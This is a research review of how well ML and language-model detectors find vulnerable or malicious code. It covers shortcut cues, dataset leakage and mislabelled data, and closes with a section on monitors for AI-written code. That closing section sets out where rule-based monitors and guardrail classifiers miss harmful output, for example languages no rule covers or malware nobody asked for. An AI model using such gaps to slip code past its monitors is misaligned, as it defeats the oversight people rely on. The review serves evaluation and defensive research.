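Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) then asked whether detectors have enough information to answer correctly. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, they reviewed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals and found that in 88% of them, detectors had to judge each function in isolation.

One example is a function that divides by a number called `num_splits`. The program crashes if a caller passes zero, but there is no flaw if every caller checks for zero first. The function's code is the same in both cases, so reading it alone doesn't show whether there is a flaw.

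To find out how common this is, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three popular datasets. They confirmed that 151 were the source of a real vulnerability. None of the 151 could be identified as vulnerable without outside context, usually the code of another function or the values that callers could pass in. The researchers also examined 90 functions labelled safe and, for 82 of them, described a context in which the function would be vulnerable. This result is less surprising, because C functions rarely check everything they receive and it is easy to imagine a caller that passes unsafe values.

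No detector can be right nearly every time by analysing a function if the function alone doesn't determine the answer. Yet the best published F1 on BigVul, one of the three datasets, was 0.96. A score that high must come from something else in the data that correlates with the labels.

This argument is strongest against near-perfect scores. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be flawed than one that checks it first, so a detector that looks for such checks could do better than chance without seeing the callers.

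The problem probably affects malicious code detection less, since the harmful behavior has to be somewhere in the code, but judging intent can still require context from outside it.

### Counting words and variables

To see what else the data might contain, Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone. Such a classifier has no information about order. It can't distinguish `check(n); divide(n);` from `divide(n); check(n);`, although only the first checks the number in time. These are its F1 scores, with a last column calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset:

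| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is striking. Words without order can hardly reveal whether a check comes before a dangerous step, but they were enough for 0.86. (Duplicated functions may have helped, a problem that the next section takes up.)

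The other two rows are weaker evidence. On Devign, the word counter's F1 is below the score for flagging everything, so accuracy is more informative. The word counter was 63% accurate, compared with 68% for the best detector and 52% for calling everything safe. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so the best detector there must use other information. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that published detectors rely on the same cues as their word counter.

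*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) measured 23 properties of each function, such as how deeply its loops are nested and how many local variables it has. On PrimeVul, a dataset of more than 220,000 C and C++ functions, a classifier trained on these properties scored an F1 of 0.203. The best fine-tuned language model, UniXcoder, scored 0.207, and random guessing scored 0.044. Using the number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the score from all 23 properties.

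The team then compared how the measurements and each model's output changed between earlier and later versions of the same functions. For UniXcoder, changes in the measurements accounted for 42% of the variation in its output changes. For two models with about 7 billion parameters, they accounted for almost none. The larger models were no better at finding flaws, so Weissberg and colleagues suspect that they use other simple features. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify those features. Calling the 42% a causal effect also slightly overstates the result, because real edits change a program's behaviour as well as its measurements.

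### Names and library calls

Renaming barely affected the detectors in Risse and Böhme's test, but Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* that the effect of renaming depends on the new names chosen.

They also saw little change with random names. But F1 fell much further when they gave safe functions names common in vulnerable training code, and vulnerable functions names common in safe training code. On BigVul, UniXcoder's F1 went from 0.38 to 0.36 with random names and to 0.18 with the misleading ones, which supply evidence for the wrong answer rather than only removing a cue. Adding library calls typical of the opposite label, in places where they would never run, had an even larger effect, lowering F1 to 0.11.

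Rahman and colleagues then tried to make detectors less dependent on these cues. Their method, CausalVul, uses a formula from the statistics of cause and effect:

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *M*) P(*M*)

Here *x* is the function, *Y* is the label, and *M* stands for surface features such as names and calls. The sum runs over possible surface features. In practice, the detector takes the surface features of another function as a second input. At test time, CausalVul pairs the function under examination with the surface features of each of 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the estimated probabilities, so that no single set of surface features can decide the result. If it used only three training functions and the estimated probabilities were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average would be 0.6.

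The method produced modest gains. On ordinary test data, F1 rose by up to about five points, for example from 0.61 to 0.66 for CodeBERT on Devign. The paper also reports improvements of up to 200% on unfamiliar datasets, but these start from very low scores. UniXcoder, trained on BigVul and tested on Devign, improved from 0.07 to 0.21, but flagging every Devign function would score about 0.63. For models trained on Devign and tested on BigVul, the best score was 0.13, barely above the 0.11 for flagging everything. The method also assumes that the model has already learned the true cause of a flaw in its internal representation, and Rahman and colleagues say they aren't sure that it has.

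### What this suggests about new languages

None of these experiments tested detectors across programming languages, so the claim that the same cues would fail there is an inference, and it is stronger for some cues than for others.

A detector that relies on names could fail in a new language in two ways. An unfamiliar name would act like a random one, removing a cue. A familiar name with a different meaning could do more damage. For example, `exec(text)` runs the text as a program in Python, while `pattern.exec(text)` in JavaScript only searches the text for a pattern. A detector that had learned from Python to associate `exec` with malicious code might raise false alarms on ordinary JavaScript.

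Library calls pose a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a memory leak in C involving `av_malloc` and `av_freep`, which reserve and release memory. Ordinary Python programs don't manage memory this way, so knowing those calls would be of little use there. For malicious packages, Cerebro translated calls into shared phrases, but even this didn't solve the problem.

Length and layout also change with the language. Adding up a list of prices in C usually takes a loop and two local variables, a counter and a running total. In Python, `sum(prices)` needs neither variable. A detector that associates many variables with danger would rate the C program as more dangerous, even though both programs do the same job. Ispas and Nisioi similarly found that length was a different clue to authorship in Python than in C++ and Java.

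Chen and colleagues' syntax-tree probe is still the clearest cross-language evidence on vulnerability detection. It suggests that detectors learn the form of the text more than names.

### When a surface cue is good evidence

Surface cues are sometimes good evidence. If a package for resizing pictures contains the path to a browser's saved passwords, that path is only text, but it is excellent evidence of theft, and human reviewers would use it too.

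A cue's value depends on whether it tracks the code's behaviour. In the memory leak example, Rahman and colleagues treat the misuse of `av_freep` as the true cause of the flaw and library names in code that never runs as misleading. The same word can be evidence or noise depending on where it appears. Repaired functions offer a practical check, because a cue that remains after the repair can't by itself show that the flaw is present.

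Even a legitimate cue may not work in another language. The path to the saved passwords would look much the same in a Python or JavaScript package, but Node's `child_process` module does not exist in Python. Removing shortcuts would therefore not guarantee that a detector transfers, because it could still rely on genuine signs of harm that exist in only one language.

### Do reasoning models still depend on these cues?

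Training a model to write out its reasoning reduces some symptoms of shortcut learning, but the evidence that it improves judgement is mixed. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable C and C++ functions and unrelated safe ones. One version of each model gave only an answer, and the other explained its answer first. The team then tested both versions on vulnerable functions and their repairs:

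| Model | Answer only: recall | FPR | Difference | With reasoning: recall | FPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 94.4% | 3.1 | 63.4% | 59.7% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.8% | 94.4% | 3.4 | 64.2% | 60.9% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 94.4% | 2.6 | 69.4% | 64.6% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 96.9% | 95.2% | 1.7 | 46.3% | 40.4% | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.4% | 94.8% | 2.6 | 58.5% | 53.5% | 5.0 |

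Without reasoning, the models flagged almost every repaired function. Huang and colleagues credit reasoning with a large reduction in false alarms, but recall fell nearly as much. The difference between recall and the false-alarm rate stayed below six points for every model, so reasoning mainly made the models flag fewer functions, both vulnerable and repaired.

Reasoning made the models less sensitive to edits that preserve the code's behaviour. These edits lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points without reasoning and by at most about 1.1 points with it. Some of that stability may only reflect weaker detection, since the F1 of a model that is close to guessing has little room to fall.

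These results are less encouraging than those for VulnLLM-R, which did much better on unseen Java with reasoning than without. The studies used different tests, but they also trained their models differently. In Huang and colleagues' study, a stronger language model wrote the training explanations after seeing the correct label and the developer's note on the change. The smaller models then had to produce similar explanations without that information. VulnLLM-R's teacher models had to work out the answer themselves, so their examples may have taught more about reaching a verdict and less about justifying one.

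Studies also disagree about what goes wrong. Huang and colleagues, who used another language model to sort the errors, attributed 32% of Qwen2.5-Coder's false alarms on repaired functions to misread control flow (the order in which code runs) and another 18% to errors about library functions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that the models it studied made almost no errors about local program structure and instead made errors of judgement. Studies also conflict on how reasoning models handle changes to the surface of code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found them more robust to such changes, while *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found them more sensitive, though better on plain code.

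Some cues come from the text around the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models identical code in three programming languages and varied only the surrounding text, such as the description of the author or the wording of the task. All eight models changed their verdicts. Alarming or reassuring text mostly changed how readily a model flagged code, moving recall and the false positive rate by similar amounts. Verdicts on flaws that require reasoning were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to the text as verdicts on flaws with recognisable surface signs, which is another reason not to dismiss surface cues altogether.

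Strong models can nevertheless find real flaws. Shahriar and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6's discovery of 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. A model could hardly do that by counting variables or recognising names. But the count leaves out any safe code the model wrongly flagged, so we can't tell from it how much the model still depends on shortcuts.

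## How do leakage and wrong labels distort test scores?

Leakage usually makes a detector look better than it is, while wrong labels can move its score in either direction. Together they can have a large effect. One language model scored an F1 of 0.68 on a popular dataset but only 0.03 on a cleaner one. Most of the evidence is about vulnerable C and C++ functions, but tests on malicious packages have similar problems, such as the near-copies that Ladisa and colleagues had to remove.

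### Copies in both the training data and the test

A detector can classify a test function correctly because it memorized the same function in training. Suppose a test has 100 vulnerable functions, 19 of them copies of training functions, and the detector flags all 19 copies but only 40% of the other 81. It flags 19 + 0.4 × 81 ≈ 51 functions, so its reported recall is 51%, although its recall on new functions is only 40%.

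That number of copies is realistic. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) searched the training data for exact copies of vulnerable test functions, ignoring spacing. They found copies of 18.9% of these functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul's developers had already removed duplicates, but their check counted functions that differed only in spacing as distinct.

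In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of leakage. They fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three vulnerability datasets, then repeated the training with part of the test set added. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) found in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* that near-copies also matter for hard-coded secrets, which are passwords and keys that programmers leave in code. They compared the 200 characters of code on either side of each of the 97,479 possible secrets in the SecretBench collection. For 69.3% of the items, this surrounding code was identical to that of another item. Another 8.7% were near-copies, which use mostly the same names and values. The study's main cutoff for near-copies was an overlap of 0.8. For example, if two snippets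 contain 11 different names and values between them and share 9, their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

They then trained four detectors on 23,352 of the items, in seven programming languages. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for guessing. Unlike F1, it uses all four counts, including harmless items correctly passed (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

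TP and FP are correct and false alarms, and FN is the number of missed secrets.

| Detector | All items | Exact copies removed | Tested only on unique items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GraphCodeBERT, only a final classifier trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GraphCodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

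Leakage also hid how much the detectors differ. The gap between the best and worst detectors was 0.08 with all the copies included and 0.25 on unique items. Some of the decline in scores may have other causes. Code that occurs only once may be harder to judge than common boilerplate, and the training data changed between the three tests.

### Later code used to predict earlier code

A random split lets a detector train on newer code than the code it is tested on, which Ding and colleagues call "time travel". Suppose a developer discovers that ten functions copy data without checking its length, and fixes all ten in one commit. A random split with 80% for training and 10% for testing would put about eight of the vulnerable functions in the training data and one in the test data. The detector could catch that one because it resembles the other eight, but before the fix nobody would have had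 those examples to train on. If 30 of 100 vulnerable test functions had similar functions from the same commit in the training data, and the detector caught 80% of those 30 but only 40% of the other 70, its overall recall would be 52%.

Time travel, or training on code written after the test code, can also lower a score. If the training data contains the repaired version of a function, a detector that relies on similarity may mark the older, vulnerable version as safe in the test. A similar mix-up may explain the oddly low scores in Shu and colleagues' seven-language test.

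Ding and colleagues avoided the problem in their own dataset, PrimeVul, by sorting functions by commit date. They used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from one commit in the same set. Their main experiments don't include a random split of the same data, so they don't show how much training on code newer than the test code would raise scores by itself.

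### Overlap between datasets

Leakage can also occur when a detector is tested on a second dataset, because the two datasets may share code. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, compared seven vulnerability datasets and found that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities are also in DiverseVul. Overlap is expected because Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul partly from DiverseVul.

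A detector trained on all of DiverseVul would already have seen about 70% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul. A detector trained on PrimeVul would have seen only about 24% of those in DiverseVul, because DiverseVul is about three times as large.

DiverseVul shares less than 1% of its vulnerabilities with VulnPatchPairs, which comes from Devign. So when Dong and colleagues trained a model on DiverseVul and it did no better than guessing on Devign, they were probably testing it on new code.

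Li and colleagues also report that removing duplicates cut the seven datasets from 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions to 100,745. Of the 203,981 removed pairs, 177,842 came from BigVul and had identical "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions. These were probably ordinary safe functions that the security fix never touched, since only about 6% of BigVul's pairs survived this step, roughly the share of its functions that are labelled vulnerable. Only 22,767 pairs (7.5% of the original total) repeated another pair in the same dataset, and nearly all of those were in CVEfixes.

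### Labels taken from security fixes

Most large vulnerability datasets get their labels from commits that fix a security flaw. The old version of every function changed by such a commit gets the label "vulnerable". But a commit that adds a missing length check may also rename a variable in a harmless logging function, which then gets the same label.

Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable from several datasets, and took estimates for four others from earlier work:

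| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels judged correct |
|---|---|
| Devign | 24% |
| BigVul | 25% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% |
| CrossVul | 48% |
| CVEfixes | 52% |
| DiverseVul | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling rule |
| SVEN (labelled by hand) | 94% |

The samples are small, and the team that built PrimeVul also judged its labels, but the differences are large.

Wrong labels can lower a good detector's test scores. Suppose a dataset labels 100 functions as vulnerable, but only 25 of them are. A perfect detector would flag those 25 and nothing else, so its measured recall would be 25%, its precision 100% and its F1 0.40.

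Wrong labels can also make a bad detector look good. With BigVul's estimated label accuracy of 25%, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.40, yet the five models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on BigVul scored 0.63 to 0.68. Even if 40% of the labels were correct, a perfect detector would reach only 0.57. Part of the models' scores must have come from flagging functions that have no flaw but resemble others with the same wrong label. This fits the high score of a simple word-count classifier on BigVul.

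Labels can also contradict each other. Suppose a commit in 2015 fixes function B, and the dataset includes the unchanged function A as a safe example. In 2018 another commit fixes a flaw in A, so the dataset also includes the same code as a vulnerable example. A detector that classifies identical code the same way must get one of the two wrong. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of the vulnerable functions in the ReVeal dataset were also listed as not vulnerable.

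PrimeVul uses stricter rules. It labels a function vulnerable if a security commit changed only that function, or if the official description of the vulnerability names it. It also does so if the description names the function's file and the commit changed no other function in that file. These rules favour flaws that a developer can fix in one place, so they make the labels more accurate but the collection less varied.

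Running a function's code gives stronger evidence of whether its label is correct. *VulValidate* (2026) used an AI agent to check functions from three C and C++ datasets this way, which took about 20 minutes of agent time per function and cost $60,000 in total. Even a confirmed defect may not be the published vulnerability, or one that an attacker can reach.

### The fall from BigVul to PrimeVul

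PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions in C and C++. When Ding and colleagues released it in 2024, it showed how little the high scores on older datasets meant. These are F1 scores for three of their fine-tuned models:

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.629 | 0.045 | 0.209 |
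| UniXcoder | 0.655 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| StarCoder2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.683 | 0.031 | 0.181 |

Recall fell along with F1 on PrimeVul. On functions that have a repaired version, StarCoder2 trained on BigVul caught about 77% of the vulnerable ones in BigVul and less than 2% of those in PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised the PrimeVul figure only to about 10%. Fewer than 3% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, and F1 tends to fall when vulnerable functions are rarer, but this isn't the main reason for the drop because rarity doesn't itself lower recall.

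PrimeVul removed copies, corrected labels and ordered the data by date at the same time, so it is hard to tell which fault distorted test scores the most. Its test functions are also more recent, and newer code may be harder for a detector trained on older code.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether models could tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version. GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, judged both versions correctly in 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs. Later models have not clearly improved. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% of the pairs right, GPT-5.2 8%, Grok 4.3 18% and the small Qwen3-8B 17%. The study doesn't include the newest models of late 2026.

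These scores are below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each function, but the models aren't worse than guessing. If a detector flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code, its expected results are:

both right = *p*(1 − *p*)

both wrong = (1 − *p*)*p*

A detector that guesses will get both versions right about as often as it gets both wrong, so one that gets both right more often has learned something about the repairs. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 got both versions right in 17.7% and both wrong in 1.9%. It usually gave both versions the same verdict, but when its verdicts differed, it was right about nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of these pairs.

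The models also judged each function in isolation, which isn't enough to decide some pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one much better result on PrimeVul, 64% of pairs correct, from a multi-agent system that first infers how the code is supposed to behave.

PrimeVul has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it. Evertz and colleagues gave seven language models the first half of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul, and none could complete any of them. A model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, but with scores this low, earlier training on PrimeVul can't be helping much.

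Pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version doesn't remove every shortcut. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, because repairs usually add code. A program that received both versions and always labeled the shorter one vulnerable would be right 87.5% of the time.

### Whole projects with very few flaws

A dataset with clean labels can still have a far higher share of vulnerable functions than real projects do. Chakraborty and colleagues built Real-Vul to test detectors on complete projects. They took the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in BigVul, including Chromium and Linux. They used the earliest 80% of the vulnerable functions for training and the rest for testing. For the remaining code, they extracted every function from a snapshot of each project. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others,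 so about 1 function in 820 is vulnerable.

Four published detectors, trained in most cases on the data from their original studies, were tested on Real-Vul. Their precision fell to between 1% and 10%, while recall was 80% to 90%. LineVul, which is based on CodeBERT, had 96% precision and 84% recall on BigVul, but 1% precision and 90% recall on Real-Vul.

The rarity of flaws explains only part of this. LineVul's scores on BigVul imply that it flagged about 0.2% of the safe functions there. At that rate, its precision on Real-Vul would have been about one third. Instead, it raised 114,629 false alarms, about 12% of the functions not known to be vulnerable. The detector itself did much worse on ordinary project code, as Ladisa and colleagues' package detector did on live uploads.

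Leakage probably explains LineVul's high recall. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions all come from BigVul, and LineVul trained on a random 80% of BigVul. Unless the team removed the shared functions, which the study doesn't mention, LineVul had already trained on most of the flaws it was tested on. Real-Vul also has the unreliable labels from BigVul.

When the team retrained LineVul on Real-Vul's earlier code, it flagged nothing at all, so it had 99% accuracy and zero recall. Retraining with equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions gave 99% recall but only 11% precision. (The exact figures need caution. The study reports an AUROC of only 0.514 for that last model, which can't be right for a detector with 99% recall and 99% accuracy.)

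### Higher scores on an unfamiliar test

Li and colleagues created two new datasets. BenchVul is a test set of more than 1,000 pairs in several languages, with 50 pairs for each of the 25 flaw types on a list of the most dangerous. Reviewers checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct. TitanVul is a training set of 38,863 vulnerable functions with their repairs. Language models selected these from the seven public datasets, and the team removed anything that was also in BenchVul.

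The team trained UniXcoder on each dataset and measured its accuracy on held-out functions from that dataset and on BenchVul. Both tests are balanced, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Training data | Test from the same dataset | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| CleanVul | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.674 |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
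| PrimeVul | 0.549 | 0.64 | 0.706 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 |

The model trained on BigVul scored best on its own test but barely distinguished vulnerable functions from repaired ones on BenchVul, where it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and about 87% of the repaired ones.

The model trained on TitanVul shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.584 on TitanVul's own test and 0.767 on BenchVul. BenchVul is probably easier. Models trained on CleanVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul also did better there than on their own tests, and reviewers chose BenchVul's pairs partly because the flaw is visible within a single function. Li and colleagues credit the quality of TitanVul's training data. That fits with TitanVul giving the best result on BenchVul, but it doesn't explain why a model would do better on unfamiliar functions than on familiar ones.

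Artificial examples may be another reason. For flaw types with too few real examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both the vulnerable function and its repair. It was told to add comments to the repair explaining the original flaw. If those comments remained in the test, they would reveal which version is safe. UniXcoder can't have learned Claude's style from TitanVul, because TitanVul contains only real code, but real repairs sometimes have explanatory comments too.

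Shared style is a bigger concern in the team's next experiment, which added 100 artificial vulnerable functions per flaw type to TitanVul, made by the same method as BenchVul's artificial functions. Accuracy rose from 0.767 to 0.874. None of the added functions were copies of test functions, but checking for copies doesn't remove a shared style. Some of the gain may be real, since the combined public data had only 21 examples of hard-coded passwords, and accuracy on that flaw rose from 0.60 to 0.83. It would help to know how much of BenchVul is artificial and what the scores were on its real functions alone, but Li and colleagues report neither.

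BenchVul also gives a rough measure of transfer between languages. DiverseVul is mostly C and C++, and the model trained on it scored 0.697 on BenchVul's 230 C and C++ pairs. If BenchVul has 1,250 pairs in total, the model scored about 0.60 on the pairs in other languages. Those pairs also contain different types of flaw, so the change of language may not explain the whole gap.

On the full test, training on CleanVul, with about 91% of its labels correct, gave better results than training on DiverseVul, with 60%. On C and C++ alone, DiverseVul did slightly better. Part of CleanVul's advantage therefore seems to come from the languages and flaws it covers, which complicates the team's claim that more accurate labels lead to better detectors.

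### Leakage across languages

Leakage can also cross from one language to another. Suppose an attacker uploads a password stealer to PyPI, then rewrites it in JavaScript for npm. The two programs may share almost no code, but both might send passwords to the same server and have the same README. If the Python version is in the training data and the JavaScript version is in the test set, a detector could catch the JavaScript version by recognising the server's address. That would help against this attacker, but it wouldn't show that the detector can recognise password theft in JavaScript.

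This could happen in practice, since Ladisa and colleagues found one campaign that ran on both registries at once. Tests of vulnerability detectors have a similar problem when code in several languages comes from one source, as it did for VulnLLM-R and Gajjar's detector.

None of these studies measured how much such leakage raised the scores, and the usual checks for duplicates would miss most of it. Ding and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, looked for identical text after removing spaces, which would miss code translated into another language. Soltaniani and Ghafari's comparison of names and values might catch some translations, but they pooled their seven languages and don't report how many copies appear in more than one language.

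Researchers often leave leakage within a single language unchecked too. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 datasets where leakage could matter. Of these, 49 never address it, and another five use a random split without removing duplicates.

A team could measure leakage across languages by first grouping malicious packages by campaign, much as *Malicious SkillBench* groups skills into families. It could then test a detector on JavaScript packages twice, once with the Python versions of the same campaigns in the training data and once without them. If the two training sets were otherwise similar, the difference in recall would show how much the detector gains from training on the same campaigns in another language.

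## What is known about monitors that check code written by AI?

A monitor can catch most of one kind of harmful AI output and miss almost all of another. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 74% of the harmful conversations in a test about malware, but only 8% of the programs containing scam web addresses in another test. Neither result is broken down by programming language. Meta tested its rule-based detector of insecure code in eight languages, but with only 50 samples for each.

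Public monitors include hand-written rules, classifiers trained to flag many kinds of harmful text, and general language models that follow a prompt. Some look for vulnerable code, others look for malicious code, and many react mainly to harmful requests from users.

### Rules for insecure code

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's Insecure Code Detector, a set of 189 hand-written rules for 50 types of weakness in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. It looks for risky coding practices, such as calling `strcpy` in C, which copies text without checking that it fits. Researchers often use it to judge code written by language models, but it isn't a learned detector and isn't meant to find malicious code.

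The rules depend heavily on the language. Some are written for weggli, a search tool for C and C++. Others are written for Semgrep, which the team used for Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, C, C++ and C#. The rest are regular expressions, which match text without parsing the code. Neither tool is listed as covering Rust, so the Rust rules are presumably all regular expressions. The developers aimed to cover about ten of the most relevant patterns for each language.

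To measure accuracy, the team labelled 50 AI-written samples per language by hand. Overall, precision was 96% and recall was 79%. These figures don't include a false positive rate, but a rough estimate is possible. Across the seven language models in the study, the detector flagged about 30% of outputs. If the labelled samples were similar, then out of 1,000 outputs:

- the detector flags 300, of which 288 are insecure and 12 are false alarms
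- the total number of insecure outputs is 288 / 0.79 ≈ 365, so it misses 77
- the false positive rate is 12 / 635 ≈ 2%

That false positive rate is low. The calculation also suggests that the models wrote insecure code in about 36% of cases, not 30%.

Bhatt and colleagues also plot precision and recall for each language. Those results are less certain, because 50 samples would contain only about 18 insecure ones, so one more miss would lower a language's recall by five or six percentage points.

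The overall recall may also overstate how much the detector would catch in ordinary use, because the team used the detector to create the test. They ran it on open-source code to find insecure practices. They then gave language models the ten lines before each one, or an instruction to write similar code, and checked the results with the same detector. These prompts therefore steered the models towards mistakes that the detector's rules cover. In everyday programming, more of the flaws would be of kinds that no rule covers.

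Meta released another rule-based tool, Code Shield, with its Llama 3 models. *aiXamine* (2025), which presents a service for testing language models, cites a reported accuracy of about 90% for Code Shield and uses it to score code in the same eight languages. A detector with 90% accuracy can still miss many insecure programs. In the calculation above, the Insecure Code Detector would be right about 911 times in 1,000 but miss a fifth of the insecure programs.

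### When no rule applies

A rule-based monitor passes anything it has no rule for. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, encountered this problem when they used Meta's detector to score five code models. Some replies were plain English, which the detector would have counted as secure because it contained no insecure code. The same would presumably happen with a program in Go or Ruby, which the rules don't cover, and a user who saw only the monitor's verdicts could wrongly conclude that the program was safe.

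Datta and colleagues first tried checking whether each reply compiled or had valid syntax. This worked for C, C++, Python and JavaScript but not for Java, Rust, PHP or C#, where build tools or other files were missing. They then had GPT-4o sort the replies, and counted everything except complete programs as insecure.

Their results also show how uneven coverage could distort comparisons between languages. Averaged over the five models, 85% of the Python outputs counted as secure, compared with 57% for C#. The models may write safer Python, but the detector's recall could also differ between the two languages. Suppose models write insecure code 40% of the time in each of two languages. A detector with 90% recall in the first and 50% in the second would flag about 36% of the outputs in the first and 20% in the second, so the second would look much safer.

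Another experiment in the study gave the models the detector's findings and asked them to revise their code. After three rounds, the share of outputs the detector rated secure rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Because the same detector supplied the feedback and the final score, it is unclear without an independent check whether some revisions removed the pattern that triggered a rule without making the program safer.

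In *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026) used the detector to score C, C++, Java and Python code. They ran a second benchmark that checks security with CodeQL and tests whether the programs work.

Some rules are much cruder. garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, has a module called `malwaregen` with detectors based on regular expressions. The documentation describes them as "tuned for recall rather than precision". One of them, `AnyCode`, counts any reply that contains code as a hit. This makes sense in a test where every prompt asks for malware, since a reply with code probably means that the model complied. It would be useless for monitoring ordinary programming, because it would flag harmless code as well as malware.

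### Safety classifiers and malware

General safety classifiers, often called guardrails, check conversations for many kinds of harm, from harassment to fraud. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 of them in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 safety policies, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models with weak safety training write examples that break each rule. The team then rewrote each example into a harmless one on the same topic, so a guardrail couldn't succeed just by spotting sensitive words.

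The cybersecurity part of the test includes a malware category. Each guardrail judged requests alone, then conversations that also included the AI's reply. These are ten of the results:

| Guardrail | Request alone: recall | FPR | With the reply: recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (prompted GPT-4o) | 83.5% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 11.1% |
| MDJudge 2 | 83.5% | 8.5% | 84.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 81.1% | 3.0% | 82.5% | 2.8% |
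| Granite Guardian (5B) | 83.2% | 11.5% | 81.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.1% | 0.6% | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.4% | 0.4% | 73.7% | 0.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 73.8% | 6.9% | 72.5% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 64.3% | 4.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 45.8% | 45.6% | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| Azure Content Safety | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Several guardrails did fairly well. Llama Guard 2 had the largest gap between recall and false positive rate, about 80 percentage points, and did better than its two successors. The small version of Llama Guard 3 performed close to chance. Azure Content Safety almost never flagged anything, which may only mean that its developers didn't design it for malware.

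For most of these guardrails, adding the reply hardly changed recall. Llama Guard 4 gained 14 points with few extra false alarms. The small version of Llama Guard 3 gained 17, but its false positive rate rose by almost as much, and Azure Content Safety lost 11. The reply seems to have helped more with clearing harmless conversations, since the false positive rate fell sharply for Granite Guardian, Bedrock and OpenAI's tool. (The two tests may contain different examples, so the comparison is approximate.)

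This suggests that most of the evidence came from the request. A guardrail can flag a conversation in which a user asks for ransomware without understanding any code. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a guardrail would detect malicious code that nobody asked for. They also provide little information about performance across programming languages, because an English request looks much the same whether the user wants Python or Rust.

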